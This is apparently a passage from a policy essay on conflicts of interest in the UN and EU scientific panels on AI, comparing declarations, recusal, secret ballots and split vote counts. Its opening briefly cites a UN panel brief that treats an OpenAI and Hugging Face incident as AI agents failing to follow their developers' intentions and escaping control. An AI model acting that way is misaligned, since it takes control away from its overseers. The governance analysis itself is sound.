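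In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel's brief on losing control of AI treats the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident mainly as a failure of AI models to follow their developers' intentions. They argue that the real failures were in the company's security and oversight, and that existing liability law already gives governments grounds to act. They also criticise the panel's "structural opacity".

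The brief mentions liability and states that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", so the difference is partly one of emphasis. Blaming the technology might help a developer avoid lawsuits, but it also suggests that the developer sells products it can't control. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone's stake affected the emphasis. The panel could have asked its members whether poor security or the agents' training contributed more to the incident, and published company employees' answers separately.

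### The EU panel's stricter rule

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, created a scientific panel that supports enforcement of the Act, helps decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and may examine developers' documents. Under Article 68, its experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must publish a declaration of interests, and the EU's AI Office must manage and prevent potential conflicts.

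The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, thought that managing conflicts of interest would not be enough. Its 2024 letter to the European Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter argues that AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly.

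ICCL also argued that AI companies could challenge decisions on the ground that the process was not objectively impartial, as a company had successfully done in March 2024 over a European decision on a medicine. This is a good reason for a panel that helps to enforce the law to have stricter rules than one that only writes reports, because a court can overturn an enforcement decision but not a finding that "experts agree".

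The letter is less convincing on how easy it would be to find neutral experts. ICCL tells the Commission that it "will not" be difficult, because European governments fund excellent academics, but a paragraph earlier it quotes a US official who finds that truly neutral academic experts are increasingly rare. If the official is right, a strict rule would leave few candidates, and the panel could lose expertise as the FDA's committees did. ICCL does suggest a sensible fallback, which is that experts with conflicts could still share what they know by joining the Act's separate advisory forum.

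The difference between the UN's and the EU's rules affects what "unanimity" means. If the EU panel reports it, none of the people who agreed works for an AI provider. If the UN panel does, they include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The EU panel could therefore reach unanimity more easily on a statement that developers dislike, but it would be more impressive coming from the UN panel.

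### Employees who disagree with their company

An employee on a panel may worry about what their employer will do if it dislikes the result. A dispute at OpenAI that did not involve a panel shows why. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides.

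OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that talking to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, was part of the job, and that OpenAI objected to how Korbak did it. In a letter, the three also worried that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

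Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The case doesn't show that OpenAI, or any other developer, would punish an employee for a vote on an expert panel. Still, an employee who has read about the dismissals may decide it is safer to abstain, or to say nothing about an unpublished test, even if their employer wouldn't object.

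A secret ballot hides how panelists vote but not what they say in the discussion beforehand, where an employee is most likely to reveal something sensitive. Before the first meeting, a panel could ask each employer to sign a short agreement that lists what the employee may discuss and commits the employer not to ask how the employee voted. If a company refuses to sign, the panel should say so in its report.

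The dispute is also a reason not to treat a company's staff as a single bloc. If Korbak, Wang and Balesni had been on a panel before October, readers might have assumed that they shared OpenAI's interests because all three worked there.

### When company staff agree more than others

Employees of AI developers don't always resist demands on their employers. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked 51 experts from leading AI developers, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what those developers should do. Almost all (98%) agreed, for example, that developers should assess a model's risks before release and let third parties audit it. On average, staff at the developers agreed with the statements more than academics and people from civil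 society did.

The developers' staff were not the most reluctant to agree, even though the statements would create work for their employers. The researchers invited experts in safety and governance, so the staff who took part may have been unusually concerned about risk. They may also have agreed because some developers already did many of the things on the list, and because a general principle is easier to support before anyone turns it into a law.

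The survey is three years old and can't show what company staff think now, but it shows that a breakdown by employer is practical even with 51 people. A breakdown can also make a result such as "98% agree" more convincing, because readers might otherwise suspect that the other 2% were the only people who would have to do the work.

### What each remedy does to the label

Imagine a panel with four employees of AI developers and eight members from elsewhere. It votes on the statement "Current safety tests would probably miss a dangerous ability in a new AI model." All eight outsiders accept it, but only one of the four employees does. Nine of 12 is 75%, which is just enough for consensus under the panel's rule. Each remedy would change what the panel publishes:

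| Remedy | Published result | What a reader would miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consensus (9 of 12) | Who disagreed, and that anyone had a stake |
| Public declarations | Consensus (9 of 12), with a list of interests | Whether the employees voted differently |
| Recusal of the employees | Unanimity (8 of 8, 4 recused) | Three objections and one acceptance |
| Secret ballot | Consensus (11 of 12), if two employees had rejected the statement only to please their employers | Whether the last objection came from an employee |
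| Equal numbers of employees and outsiders | Limited agreement (7 or 8 of 12), if each group votes at the same rate | That the groups disagree |
| Separate counts | Consensus (9 of 12: 1 of 4 employees, 8 of 8 others) | Why the employees disagree |

The same opinions about safety tests can produce all three labels, depending on which remedy the panel uses, if any. Recusal makes the panel look more united than it is, and equal numbers make it look less certain.

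Declarations of interest take little effort and every panel should publish them, but they don't show how members voted. In this example, a reader might suspect that the four employees had pushed the panel towards its conclusion, when three of them had opposed it.

Recusal works best when one member has a narrow conflict, such as over a statement about a test they designed. When a whole group shares a conflict, recusal works badly because the panel loses everyone with inside knowledge. A compromise is to let employees give evidence but not vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* takes a similar approach. Its main committee would have no members with direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry.

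If the three employees sincerely believe that their tests are good, the vote will still be nine of 12 in a secret ballot. That result is useful because it lets the panel rule out fear of the employer as the main explanation for their votes.

Balanced membership has a different weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as balance. Six company employees and six outsiders would be one balanced panel. Four employees, four academics and four people from safety charities would be another, and it might reach a different label. Balance probably improves the discussion, since each side has to answer the other, but it doesn't make the panel's total a neutral measure of expert opinion.

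Separate counts keep the most information. In the example, the ministry can see from them that the people who know the tests best mostly disagree with the people who have no commercial reason to defend them, which the label "consensus" alone would not show. The ministry could then ask the companies to let an independent laboratory plant a dangerous ability in a model and see whether the companies' tests find it.

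The difference between the groups also has to be larger than chance would easily produce. If the three rejections were distributed at random among the 12 members, the chance that all three came from the four employees would be 1 in 55. The chance that at least two came from employees would be much higher, about 24%. A panel that breaks down 100 close votes by employer will probably find a few large splits that are due to chance alone. It should choose the groups before the vote and print the counts for every main finding, not just those where the split looks interesting.

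On a panel this small, readers can work out individual votes from separate counts. Here they can tell how each of the eight outsiders voted. If two of the four employees work for the same company, that company can also work out that at least one of them rejected the statement.

The panel could avoid most of this by reporting each group's total votes across all its main findings. With ten findings, it might report that employees cast 22 of their 40 votes to accept, and the others 71 of their 80. Readers would see that the groups tend to disagree, and no employer could identify a particular vote. But the ministry would no longer know whether the groups disagree about safety tests. A larger panel has less need to combine votes, and the UN's 40 members could probably form groups big enough to report on each finding.

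### Who gets to see the declarations

International scientific bodies differ in how much they let outsiders see. Tucker and colleagues compare three of these bodies, and the table adds the two AI panels and what a reader can do with the information.

| Body | Members' declarations | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | A searchable public database of individual forms | Look up any member at any time |
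| World Health Organization | Disclosure ahead of meetings and reports | Consider the interests before the advice comes out |
| IPCC | Confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews | Trust the committee |
| EU scientific panel on AI | A public declaration from each expert, as the AI Act requires | Look up the experts |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members must disclose, but the panel had published no individual declarations by July 2026 | Search for members' employers and funders |

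The IPCC keeps its members' disclosure forms private, which may make members more honest about a spouse's shares or a personal dispute and prevents opponents from searching the forms for embarrassing details. But this approach depends on readers trusting the institution, and the UN panel is new. Tucker and colleagues think the panel should publish itemised declarations because it itself warns about concentrated power in the AI industry. They also want a standing committee that can require members to recuse themselves, because publishing a conflict doesn't remove it.

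The medical evidence suggests that an AI panel should ask members to disclose who funds the organisations they help to run, as well as their jobs, shares and fees, because many of the FDA's patient representatives had ties of that kind. The panel should also ask how much of a member's income comes from each company. This would distinguish a researcher with one large client from a researcher with five small ones, which matters if Pham-Kanter's findings carry over to AI.
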